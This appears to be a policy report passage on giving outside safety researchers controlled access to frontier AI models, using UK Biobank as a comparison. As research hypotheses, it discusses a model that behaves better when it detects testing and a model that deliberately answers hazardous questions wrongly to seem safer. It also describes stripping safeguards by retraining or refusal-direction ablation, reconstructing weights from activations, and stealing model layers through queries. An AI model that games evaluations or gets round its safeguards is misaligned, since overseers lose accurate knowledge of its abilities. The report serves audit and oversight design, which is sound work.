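### What researchers want to see

Suppose Amara Cole, an invented computer scientist at a British university, suspects that a new model recognises when someone is testing it and behaves better during tests. She can send it prompts, but good behaviour in all her tests is what she would expect if she were right.

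She could learn more from the model's activations. She might run the model on 1,000 prompts, half of them tests and half ordinary requests, and record the values it computes at one stage. She could then train a simple classifier to use those values to tell the tests from the ordinary requests. If the classifier also worked on new prompts of similar length and style, the activations would probably contain information about the difference. To find out whether this information affects the model's behaviour, she would have to change the values while the model runs and see whether its answers change.

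*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example about flattery. If a classifier cannot predict from a model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than a set of answers that show no pandering. It isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

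Activations are only one of the things Cole might ask for.

| Material | What researchers could do with it | What could go wrong if it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Look for what a model registers about its situation | Someone could reconstruct parts of the model |
| Weights | Run any experiment, including retraining | Anyone could use the model and remove its safeguards |
| Training data and methods | Explain why a model behaves as it does | Competitors could copy the methods, and attackers could look for weaknesses |
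| Versions without safety training | Measure what a model can do when it does not refuse | Users could get help with serious crimes |
| Hazardous evaluation data | Repeat and check tests of dangerous abilities | Readers could learn from the answers, and developers could train on the questions |

Versions of a model without safety training are useful because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is able to answer. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a power station may be unable to, or it may refuse only because of its safety training. In the second case, someone may later find a prompt that gets round the refusal, or remove the refusal by retraining the model on a few examples.

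### Why developers want to choose their own partners

A developer has good reasons to decide who studies its models. It would lose a great deal if the weights leaked, and it knows best which details would help an attacker. It can also check five partners far more carefully than 500. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders should see more, but accepts much of this case. An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters learns how to get past them. One who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise the access, often in the weeks before a release.

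The drawback is that the company picks its own auditors. Casper and colleagues point out that a thorough audit could expose poor performance or weak safety practices and lead to legal trouble, so developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see. Auditors who hope to be invited back may also soften a critical report.

Several proposals would take decisions like this away from the companies. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* notes that OpenAI decided for itself which applications of GPT-3 to permit, and suggests that a trusted, neutral third party could make such decisions instead. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) cites a 2022 Stanford proposal for an independent board to review requests for deeper access, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asks policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme.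 By January 2026 developers were still deciding for themselves, which is unsurprising because these proposals ask companies to give up control and offer them little in return.

### The case for publishing the weights

If a company publishes a model's weights, Cole can study the model without anyone's permission. She can run any experiment she likes, keep the same version for years and let a critic repeat her work. Researchers the company has never heard of can do the same, which matters if nobody can predict who will find the important fault. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that competition is making AI companies more restrictive. It adds that some, including the developers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, have published at least part of their systems, so users can evaluate them independently.

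Open publication also limits the companies' power. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes a policy at Anthropic that could silently worsen some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. If Cole's prompts had triggered such a policy, she would have unknowingly published findings about a degraded model, which could not happen with a copy on her own computer.

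The objection to publishing model weights is that publication is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that people can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and that users can also weaken them by accident. Licences are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used one for military purposes. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model's weights only after showing that the model was safe enough.

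Studying published models also can't answer every question about unpublished ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the task, though they expected the gap to shrink. If Cole waited for an open model as capable as the closed one she suspects, she might well learn how such models recognise tests, but too late to affect the decision to release the closed one.

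### Using a model without holding a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes an option between keeping an AI model secret and publishing it. A model's weights are information that people can copy, but they are also a tool when run on the right computer. Under structured access, a developer lets people use the tool through an online service without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. The developer must control both what people use the model for and their ability to modify or reproduce it. Without the second control, users could make a version that lacked the first.

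Shevlane argued that withholding selected information works badly for software, because no amount of information is enough for good uses but too little for harmful ones. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot that often produced offensive text, and published it without the code needed to generate replies. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose. A developer who instead offers software as an online service can block particular uses, watch for abuse and withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous.

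This arrangement does not suit safety researchers well. A company that summarises contracts with a model only needs to use it, but Cole wants to know how it works. Shevlane thought developers could let academics run tests on a model's internals without handing over the model, but did not establish which tests the academics needed.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said that access to models strongly influenced which projects they took on. Eight complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. One researcher had attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the company had not trained it that way.

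The access researchers needed varied widely between fields. Those who measured what models could do still had plenty of work that required only prompting a model and reading its answers. One interviewee said that for interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, "you'd need everything".

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a service for trusted researchers. It would keep old versions of models available, show the probability of each possible next word, allow retraining, and offer sets of related models with better information about each. This would have helped many of the people they interviewed. But their core list of features did not include access to activations or weights, so the service would not have been enough for Cole.

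Casper and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that query-only access is too weak for a serious audit. Nobody can try every prompt, so an auditor who finds no failures can't conclude that there are none. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to run any analysis on the weights and activations while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. Auditors could write their programs using a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, much as OpenSAFELY's users write theirs using made-up patient records. For work that needs unrestricted access, they could visit a secure room at the company.

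Some specialists put more value on queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit. Query access shows how a system behaves in practice, works for any design and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper's position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because a minimum may not be enough, and it isn't enough to answer Cole's question.

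### How activations can give away weights

Keeping the weights on the company's servers does not always keep them secret. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of values would let a user reconstruct the weights.

Suppose one step in a model takes a list of *n* numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a table of weights, *W*, to produce a new list, *y* = *Wx*. If the service shows Cole both *x* and *y*, she can collect *n* different inputs and put them side by side in a square table, *X*, with the matching outputs in another table, *Y*. As long as none of her inputs is a combination of the others, she can then calculate the weights exactly:

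*W* = *YX*<sup>−1</sup>

Each word or part of a word that the model processes gives her one such pair. If *n* is 8,000, she needs about 8,000 pairs, or roughly a short story's worth of text. Rounding errors would increase that amount, but an honest study of activations could easily use a thousand times as much text. A query limit low enough to protect the weights would therefore be far too low for her research.

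She would have recovered only one step of the model, and would have to repeat the process for each of the others. The service could also show her *x* or *y* but never both, or return only the finished result of her analysis. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone settle the dispute. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to design a service flexible enough for auditors and secure enough for developers.

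*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a British trial of a different solution. The government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) did not want to reveal its biology questions, and Anthropic did not want to reveal its model's weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, brought the questions and the model together in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs only approved code. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had accepted. Anthropic saw the institute's code but not its questions, and the institute never had the weights.

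The trial shows that two organisations can run a test together while each keeps a secret. Doing this with the largest models would take much more engineering, and Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time. The institute was also running tests it had already written, whereas Cole would want to look at some activations, have an idea and try something else. Both sides would have to approve each new program.

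### What evaluators get before a release

Companies increasingly ask outside evaluators to test new models before release. Charnock and colleagues report that these evaluators can usually send prompts to the model, sometimes see its written reasoning, and usually have days rather than weeks. In 2025 the British institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI told METR, another evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which was useful information, but METR could not check it.

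The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a higher standard. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code does not define. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
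| 1 | Prompts and answers | Minimal | A small update, or a model that poses little risk |
| 2 | Some internals, and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| 3 | Full view of activations and related values, and freer retraining | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

The levels would at least make reports easier to compare. If a company announced that outsiders had tested its model at level 1, readers would know that they had not looked inside it. Allowing more time also has a drawback, because a company may keep changing its model during those 20 days, and the evaluators could then be testing a different version from the one it releases.

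Security specialists have begun to work out how to give outsiders this access safely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI (2026), recommends time limits on access and matches types of access to types of threat. It covers independent researchers and evaluation companies but not government regulators.

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns of a growing gap between the models that company employees and outside safety researchers can use. It argues for equal access, mainly so that outsiders can use the strongest models to work on safety problems. That would help Cole write code and analyse data faster, but it would not let her see the models' activations.

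### Other schemes for sharing sensitive material

Cole could do most of her experiment today on an open-weight model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project based at Northeastern University, was set up to let researchers work on the internals of models too large for their own computers. They write a program that reads or changes activations, send it to the project's machines and receive the results. David Bau, who leads the project, is one of Casper's co-authors.

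This shows that interpretability research can be done remotely, but not that remote access would protect a secret model. Anyone can download the weights of the models involved, so the project has to ration computing time rather than guard the weights. GovAI's *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* made the more ambitious proposal that America's national AI research resource invite companies, universities and government bodies to place their own models behind a shared service.

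Companies also vet some of the people who use models that are good at finding security flaws. In 2026 OpenAI opened a programme for security work to users who verified their identity, and Anthropic first offered its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in important software. These programmes give defenders a head start by providing a stronger or less restricted tool, but they do not let users see how it works.

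Researchers who write hazardous test questions have usually published only the milder ones. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which a group led by the Center for AI Safety released in 2024, contains more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The group published questions that are close to dangerous knowledge and held back some that it judged too hazardous. Anyone can use the public questions, but they measure dangerous knowledge only indirectly.

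In biology, some organisations give different users different levels of access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, through an online service, while academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights. The paper also reports that Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, have set up tiered access to data and software from a study that tested whether AI could disguise dangerous DNA sequences well enough to get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.

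| Scheme | Who can take part | What they can use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Chosen evaluators and government institutes | Mostly prompts and answers | The developer |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Registered researchers | Internals of open-weight models | The project |
| Companies' security programmes | Verified users or chosen organisations | More capable or less restricted models | The developer |
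| WMDP | Anyone, for the published part | Milder test questions | The benchmark's authors |
| AlphaFold 3 | Anyone online; non-commercial users for downloads | Predictions, or the weights | Google DeepMind |
| DNA-screening study | Applicants who meet the conditions of each tier | Hazardous data and software | Microsoft and IBBIS |

None of these would let Cole apply to study the activations of a closed frontier model. A company might give her access if she asked, but only as a favour.

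### Grading biological tools and data by danger

The most detailed access rules proposed in 2026 are for biology. Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could download the safest tools, but to use the most dangerous ones, people would have to prove who they are, show that they belong to the scientific community and describe a specific project that needs the tool.

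The requirements drop by one level if the user works through an online service instead of downloading the tool. Using a level 4 tool online, for example, requires only a verified identity and a good reason, the same as downloading a level 3 tool. This follows the Five Safes idea that one control can make up for another, so a safer setting allows looser checks on people. Carter and Butchello add that online services are often more open in practice, because many scientists lack the computers or skills to run a downloaded model.

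Interviewees worried about cost and fairness. Small organisations would have to pay for hosting, legal advice and staff to check each applicant. Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at famous institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for the data that such tools learn from.

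| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below (the vast majority of biological data) | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | How some animal viruses spread between species or avoid detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
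| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

Some evidence suggests that controlling data would work. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain virus data, and the models did worse on tasks about viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors retrained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting other such sequences. Anyone with an open model and the missing data could therefore restore at least part of the lost ability. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that developers can publish more models safely if the most dangerous data are controlled.

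The scheme would cover only newly created data, and much existing data is already public. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, points out that American rules restrict who may hold certain dangerous pathogens but not who may read their genetic sequences, many of which are in an open database. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will spread. If other models can do the same, controls on the more detailed experimental data at levels 3 and 4 will achieve less.

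Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to decide who gets access, because they don't trust scientists or their funders to judge the risks objectively. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed date and could appeal. The group proposes this because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months over requests for genetic data, and applicants have little chance of challenging a refusal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Restrictions on data about a pathogen would lift if it caused a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly does the most good. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case for such controls in *Science*.

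### Who has compared AI with health data?

Writers on access to AI have seldom used UK Biobank as a precedent. Shevlane compared AI developers with laboratories that make DNA to order, and Casper and colleagues looked to nuclear inspectors and financial auditors. The few who mention UK Biobank draw different lessons from it.

Özcan and colleagues come closest to recommending UK Biobank's model for AI, citing it and dbGaP, an American genetic archive, as precedents for letting vetted users download the weights of advanced models. But they wrote in July 2025, a year after UK Biobank had stopped offering downloads by default. Its later trouble with unconfirmed deletions and files on public websites makes it a poor precedent for downloadable weights.

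Carter and Butchello only list UK Biobank among several services whose screening of users could offer lessons for biological AI tools. That is still fair after April 2026, although one of the lessons is that a screened user may share a login with an unscreened person.

In a May 2026 memo, Judd attributes UK Biobank's large research output to its "unified access framework" and wants the United States to bring together its own scattered biological data. But Judd bases the design of the access system on All of Us, an American study whose users cannot download individual records.

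Bloomfield and colleagues apply the Five Safes to hazardous data and recommend secure environments like those used for health records. They would check outputs for dangerous biological information as well as personal details, and would not let researchers export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. They do not name UK Biobank, but one of their four examples is DNAnexus, the company behind UK Biobank's platform. They say that only checked outputs can leave these environments, which was not true of UK Biobank's platform when their paper appeared in February 2026.

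Records of what people say to AI systems may be the closest match between the two fields. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that OpenSAFELY could inspire ways for researchers to study user data and learn how AI affects society. Like medical records, conversations with a chatbot can reveal private details, such as an illness, an affair or a debt, and the person described may be recognisable even without a name.

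## Which parts of the UK Biobank model would work for AI safety research?

Amara Cole, the hypothetical computer scientist who wants to study a closed frontier model, has nobody to apply to. Health researchers can apply to UK Biobank, a single body that vets applicants and signs the same contract with every institution. An AI version could copy the vetting, contracts and publication rules fairly closely. It should not copy the central store of data, and it would need much stricter control over what information leaves. UK Biobank's approach suits hazardous test questions better than model internals, mainly because of who owns each.

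### Comparing the material

| Feature | UK Biobank's records | Model internals | Hazardous evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A charity set up to share them | Companies that compete with each other | Government institutes, non-profits and companies |
| Who has to agree | Volunteers, and the public bodies that supply records | The developer | Whoever wrote the questions |
| Main harm from a leak | Loss of privacy | Anyone can run the model and strip its safeguards | Help for attackers, and spoiled tests |
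| Useful number of users | Thousands | Perhaps dozens of teams for each model | Perhaps dozens of teams |
| Whether staff can check outputs | Tables easily, trained models with difficulty | Scores easily, activations and transcripts with difficulty | Scores easily, but anything that quotes an answer is unsafe |
| How fast it dates | It gains value for decades | Within months or a few years | Tests wear out quickly, but dangerous answers may not |
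| Who pays | Public funders, charities, companies and users | The developer for the model, nobody yet for shared access | Mostly governments and charitable funders |

UK Biobank's founders wrote wide access into its rules before it had any data to share. AI developers have less reason to share their model weights with outside researchers, because they sell the use of those weights, have rivals who would like to see them, and lose little by refusing. People who write test questions about hazardous topics usually have more reason to cooperate, because others find it hard to trust a test that only one laboratory can run. They hold back their most dangerous questions for fear of a leak, so a safe way to share them would help.

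Consent is a poor guide for AI. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to risk their own privacy, and they can withdraw. A developer that agrees to share its model's internals accepts a risk on behalf of other people, because a leaked model could harm anyone. Those people were never asked and can't withdraw. An AI host would need someone to represent them. UK Biobank offers a modest precedent, since two members of its participant panel now sit on its ethics committee, according to its annual report.

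If a model leaked once, every attacker who obtained the file could use it. At the invented leak rate used earlier, 0.1% a year for each institution, 20 institutions with copies would have about a 2% chance of a leak each year. A data holder might accept that risk for blood pressure readings but not for the weights of a frontier model, so outside researchers should not get copies of the weights.

The case for admitting thousands of users is also weaker for AI safety research, even though it is as hard to predict who will find a fault in a model as who will find a cause of dementia. Most researchers can look for faults in open-weight models first, and they need a closed model only to check whether a finding holds in a more capable model.

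Fast access matters more for AI safety research than for research on health records. A wait of several months hardly affects a study of dementia, but a developer might replace its best model in that time. An AI host could approve a team and its method once, then let the team use that method on each new model after a short check.

Hazardous answers may stay dangerous long after the test stops being useful. A test loses its value once developers have trained on the questions or their models score nearly full marks, but instructions for making a weapon would still work. The host would have to keep guarding old questions and their answers after researchers had stopped using them.

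### One request and the Five Safes

Suppose Cole suspects that a frontier model deliberately gives wrong answers to hazardous questions, which would make it look safer than it is. She asks to record its activations while it answers 1,000 hazardous biology questions and 1,000 harmless science questions.

She would first tell the model to answer half of the harmless questions honestly and half wrongly, then train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Then she would run the probe on the hazardous questions. If it often classified those answers as deliberately wrong, that would suggest the model was deliberately withholding correct answers. It would not be conclusive, because the probe might have learned to detect her instruction to answer wrongly rather than deception.

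A committee judging whether this was a safe project would ask why Cole couldn't use an open-weight model. She should be able to show that her probe works on one, and that the closed model's test scores need explaining. The developer and the author of the questions would have to agree. The host would then publish a summary saying that the project tests whether a model conceals knowledge of biology, without including sample questions.

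The host could check people more strictly than UK Biobank does because there would be so few people to check. Cole, for example, might have two colleagues. The host could confirm their identities in person, ask whether any of them worked for a rival developer, and make them use a supervised room for the most dangerous material. UK Biobank could not do this for 22,000 researchers, but such checks would have stopped the student and the temporary worker who used colleagues' accounts to reach its platform.

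Cole also needs less data than she asked for. She doesn't have to read the hazardous questions, because software can put them to the model and, for each question, give her an ID number, the broad subject and whether the model was right. She can begin with the activations from one layer, or stage, of the model. Having only one layer would also make it much harder to work out the weights by comparing a step's inputs with its outputs.

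For a safe setting, the model would stay on the developer's servers and the questions would arrive encrypted, as in the British trial with a secure enclave. Cole would run her programs beside the model, without internet access. The host should receive its own copy of the activity logs as the system writes them, because UK Biobank had to get its logs from its platform supplier after the April 2026 listings.

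The outputs are the hardest part. If each question and its answer total 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the 2,000 questions produce a million tokens. Cole would get eight billion numbers from a layer that computes 8,000 values per token, or about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Her finished probe would be about 8,000 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, which is a millionth of the size.

| Result | Could it leave? | Reason |
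|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics, such as the probe's accuracy by broad subject | Yes, after a check | They contain no questions, answers or activations |
| Her analysis code | Yes, after a check | It could have test questions or results embedded in it |
| The trained probe | Usually not at first | It could help someone who later obtained the weights |
| Transcripts of harmless questions | A limited sample | Large numbers could help to train a rival model |
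| Transcripts of hazardous questions | No | They may contain dangerous answers |
| Raw activations | No | They could reveal the questions or parts of the model |

The probe does nothing without the model it was trained on, but it could still be risky to release. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that removing a single pattern from a model's activations stopped it from refusing harmful requests. A probe that marks where a model stores dangerous knowledge might give a thief a similarly simple way to get at it. The host could keep the probe inside its controlled environment, where other approved teams could use it.

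Summary statistics can also reveal answers, by the same subtraction that exposed Margaret Hill's dementia. Suppose Cole reports that the model got 70 of 100 questions right, then drops one question and reports 69 of 99. The model must have got the dropped question right. Anyone who knew which question it was could ask the public version of the model, and if it gave the same answer as in Cole's test, they would have the correct answer. The host should round such scores and keep a record of what it has already released.

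Cole could still write a useful paper from percentages, her code and a description of her method. Other researchers could not check her results on their own computers, so the host should let a second team rerun her code on the same version of the model. The developer would therefore have to keep old versions available for a year or two.

### When answers carry the model with them

An average blood pressure doesn't contain anyone's medical record, but each answer from a model is a small sample of what the model can do. A developer who collects enough answers can use them to train another model to imitate the original, a method called distillation.

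On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which owns the marketplace where sellers listed UK Biobank's records. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official calls it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers describe it as one factor among several.

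Sometimes a small number of answers from one model is enough to improve another. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model, and it then did better than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The open-weight model already knew a lot of mathematics, so the examples probably taught it to use its knowledge more than they added to it. Even so, Cole's request is for 2,000 questions, twice as many, and an output check that looked only for very large files would miss a transfer of this kind.

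A model's answers can also reveal some of its weights directly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary paid service to recover the whole final layer of two older models for less than $20 in queries. That layer is only a small part of each model, but they recovered it without access to the models' internals.

These risks are a reason to limit what Cole takes away, but a weak reason to refuse her request, because any customer can already collect ordinary answers. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a company could spend $1,250 and get 50 times as much text as her whole experiment, without a committee's approval. A research service adds danger only when it offers things customers can't buy, such as activations, a model's full private reasoning or a version without safety training, so the host should concentrate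 its checks on those.

### What AI researchers could copy

A single host that reviewed access would save a lot of negotiation. If 40 teams each wanted to study models from five developers, they would need 200 private agreements. If every team and developer signed with the host instead, they would need only 45. A new team would add one agreement instead of five.

UK Biobank refuses to negotiate its contract, which inconveniences university lawyers but gives famous and obscure laboratories the same terms. An AI host could also use a fixed contract with researchers, but it would have to negotiate with developers. The most important clause in the developers' contracts would be about publication. A developer could reasonably ask for 90 days to fix a serious fault before Cole described it in public, but it should not be able to stop her from publishing.

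The host could also publish a summary of every approved project, as UK Biobank does, and of every project it refused. Outsiders could then see whether it was turning away critics of a particular company. UK Biobank's rule that researchers return their results would work well too. Cole's recordings and her probe could stay in the system for the next approved team, much as UK Biobank's users share measurements that took one group years to develop. This would save computing time and reduce the number of people who have to handle the hazardous questions.

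Letting researchers analyse data without taking copies is the feature most worth adopting, and UK Biobank has begun to extend it in a way that suits AI. In 2025 it started to allow its data to be used on other organisations' computing systems if they could show controls equivalent to those on its own platform. Members of a drug-company group were testing the arrangement. For AI, the host could certify secure systems run by the developers. Cole would apply to the host but work on the developer's computers, under rules that the host set and checked.

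Certification of a similar platform for AI safety research would have to test more than it did for UK Biobank's. UK Biobank follows ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and commissions attempts to break into its systems, but neither measure prevented approved accounts from exporting volunteers' records. An inspector should log in as an approved researcher and try to export restricted material.

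Checks also have to continue after approval. Inoue wants this oversight to be proportionate and to add to the existing review of applications. A team that receives only test scores might need to file a yearly report, while a team that records activations should have someone monitoring its work as it happens.

### Whether developers would take part

An independent host might find that no company would give it anything to share. UK Biobank had a similar problem with records from general practitioners. Its volunteers had consented to share them, but after 2016 each practice in England had to approve any further release. UK Biobank tried hard to make approval simple, but very few practices agreed. The effort moved forward only when the government arranged to instruct practices to send the records to NHS England, which would take over legal responsibility for sharing them.

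The practices had little to gain from agreeing and would have taken on some legal risk. AI developers are in the same position, with far more money at stake. A few might join because they want credible outside testing or because a rival has joined. Planning for government pressure would be safer, since governments could make access a condition of buying a company's models or require it by law. The EU's code of practice already calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, and a host could help define "appropriate".

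Developers could set conditions in return. NHS England would not let researchers have the new records until UK Biobank had output checks, and a developer could fairly insist on the same. Real security objections can be hard to tell from excuses. If a company objected to Cole's request, a security specialist both sides had accepted in advance could decide within two weeks whether the objection was valid.

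Evidence on how companies treat outsiders' findings is mixed. When Carlini's team reported its attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder, and the team published its findings. After researchers complained, Anthropic reversed its policy of silently worsening some answers. However, the image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its system could reproduce frames from well-known films, as he and Gary Marcus describe in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that some researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued if they test models or publish what they find.

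These are a few well-known cases, and they leave out researchers who kept quiet. But they suggest that companies respond better to a fault they can fix than to a finding that threatens their business. Under a host's contract, a developer could not cut off a researcher's access over a result it disliked, because only the host could end access, and only if the researcher broke the rules.

### Who controls the host

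A host could also come to favor insiders. Its reviewers would know the established safety researchers, many of whom have worked for the developers, and might trust their applications more readily. A critic from an unknown university could wait months and then be refused.

UK Biobank's practice offers some protection, because it approves almost any project that meets the rules and does not try to pick the best. An AI host could not approve every project that qualified, since each would need scarce computing time and close supervision. But it could set out its requirements in advance, choose by lottery among the projects that met them, and give written reasons for refusals. Applicants should be able to appeal to somebody who had no part in the decision.

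UK Biobank's two legal members, UK Research and Innovation and Wellcome, may each appoint one director, and the board appoints the others with the two members' agreement. These members fund UK Biobank but are not the subject of its research. If AI developers held the same position, they would help choose the people who decide on their critics' applications. Developers could instead have an advisory group, like the one through which companies tell UK Biobank what they need from its data.

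A host that is independent of AI developers would still need someone to hold it accountable. After more than three years of examining UK Biobank, the campaign group medConfidential was struck by "how little institutional change there has been" (*Annex 4 UK Biobank*, 2026). The group is a persistent critic, but insiders did run UK Biobank's inquiry. An AI host should have an outside inspector from the start, appointed by a funder or a government, with the right to publish.

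### Whether the host would be a target

No research programme could justify building a central store of frontier model weights, because it would attract every capable intelligence service. If the weights stayed with their developers, a thief who broke into the host would find only applications, logs and contracts. The hazardous questions could also stay with the people who wrote them.

An attacker who took over the host's systems might still be able to send requests to several developers at once under an approved researcher's name. Each developer should therefore check identities itself and keep the ability to disconnect from the host. It should also treat anything researchers upload as unsafe, since a submitted program could contain an attack.

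Separate systems would also limit the damage from a closure. UK Biobank had one platform, so when it closed over three listings, work on thousands of projects stopped for more than six months. If Cole's team misused one developer's model, that developer could shut its system while projects on other developers' models continued.

### What a small version would cost

The estimate below starts from UK Biobank's accounts for the year to September 2025. It is for a host with 40 active projects, about 100 researchers and three developers that keep their models on their own servers.

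| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 people at £120,000 each, including pensions and taxes | £2.4m |
| Secure software and support | About what UK Biobank spent from its platform fund in the year to September 2024 | £2.1m |
| Running the models | 32 specialised chips for each developer, all year, at £2 an hour | £1.7m |
| Law, insurance, ethics advice and security testing | A rough allowance | £0.8m |
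| Total | | £7.0m |

UK Biobank's 319 staff cost £18.1 million, or about £57,000 each. The estimate uses roughly twice that, £120,000, because the host would compete with AI companies for engineers, and even this may be too low. At £200,000 each, the total would rise to £8.6 million.

Four of the 20 staff would check outputs. UK Biobank's estimate of 80 checkers for its 3,800 projects works out to about one for every 48. At that rate, 40 projects would need less than one checker. Having four would allow nearly five times as much effort per project, which seems sensible when a dangerous answer might be hidden in an ordinary sentence. Of the other 16 staff, six would build and maintain software, four would review applications, three would work on security, and three would handle management, contracts and support.

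The software figure is the least certain. UK Biobank's spending from its platform fund rose from £2.1 million to £7.5 million in a year as researchers moved onto the platform, and that excludes £2.3 million of donated cloud storage. A host with 100 users would need far less capacity, but it would have to connect to three developers' systems, and nobody has built that. UK Biobank plans to buy its next platform, its cloud hosting and its output checks separately. An AI host could leave most of the hosting to developers, who might also donate the computing time.

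The total comes to £175,000 per project. UK Biobank spent £47.3 million that year on everything it did, including brain scans, or about £12,400 for each project under way. The AI host would cost about 14 times as much per project, and access fees would cover only about 1% of that. UK Biobank earned £7.9 million from access to data, about £2,100 per project, and at that rate 40 projects would bring in £83,000.

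A host that held only hazardous questions would be much cheaper. Researchers would send it a model, or a connection to one, and the host would run the questions and return scores. It would cost about £1.8 million a year, covering eight staff, £500,000 for computing and £300,000 for legal work and security. It could test open-weight models without their developers' permission, so it could start sooner and build a record that might persuade developers to share more.

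Before paying for the larger version, a funder would have to secure

- signed agreements from at least two developers, which cover future models, set a deadline for giving access and rule out a veto on publication;
- output checks that work before the first researcher logs in, which UK Biobank's platform lacked;
- the right to inspect developers' research systems and keep the logs;
- government guidance on applicants from abroad, like the UK government's for genomic data, and on who would be liable for a leak;
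- five years of money that no developer could withdraw.

A funder should secure the developers' agreements first, because the platform would be empty without them. The funder could spend a few hundred thousand pounds on lawyers and a trial with one team, then commit the £35 million for five years only if two companies had signed.
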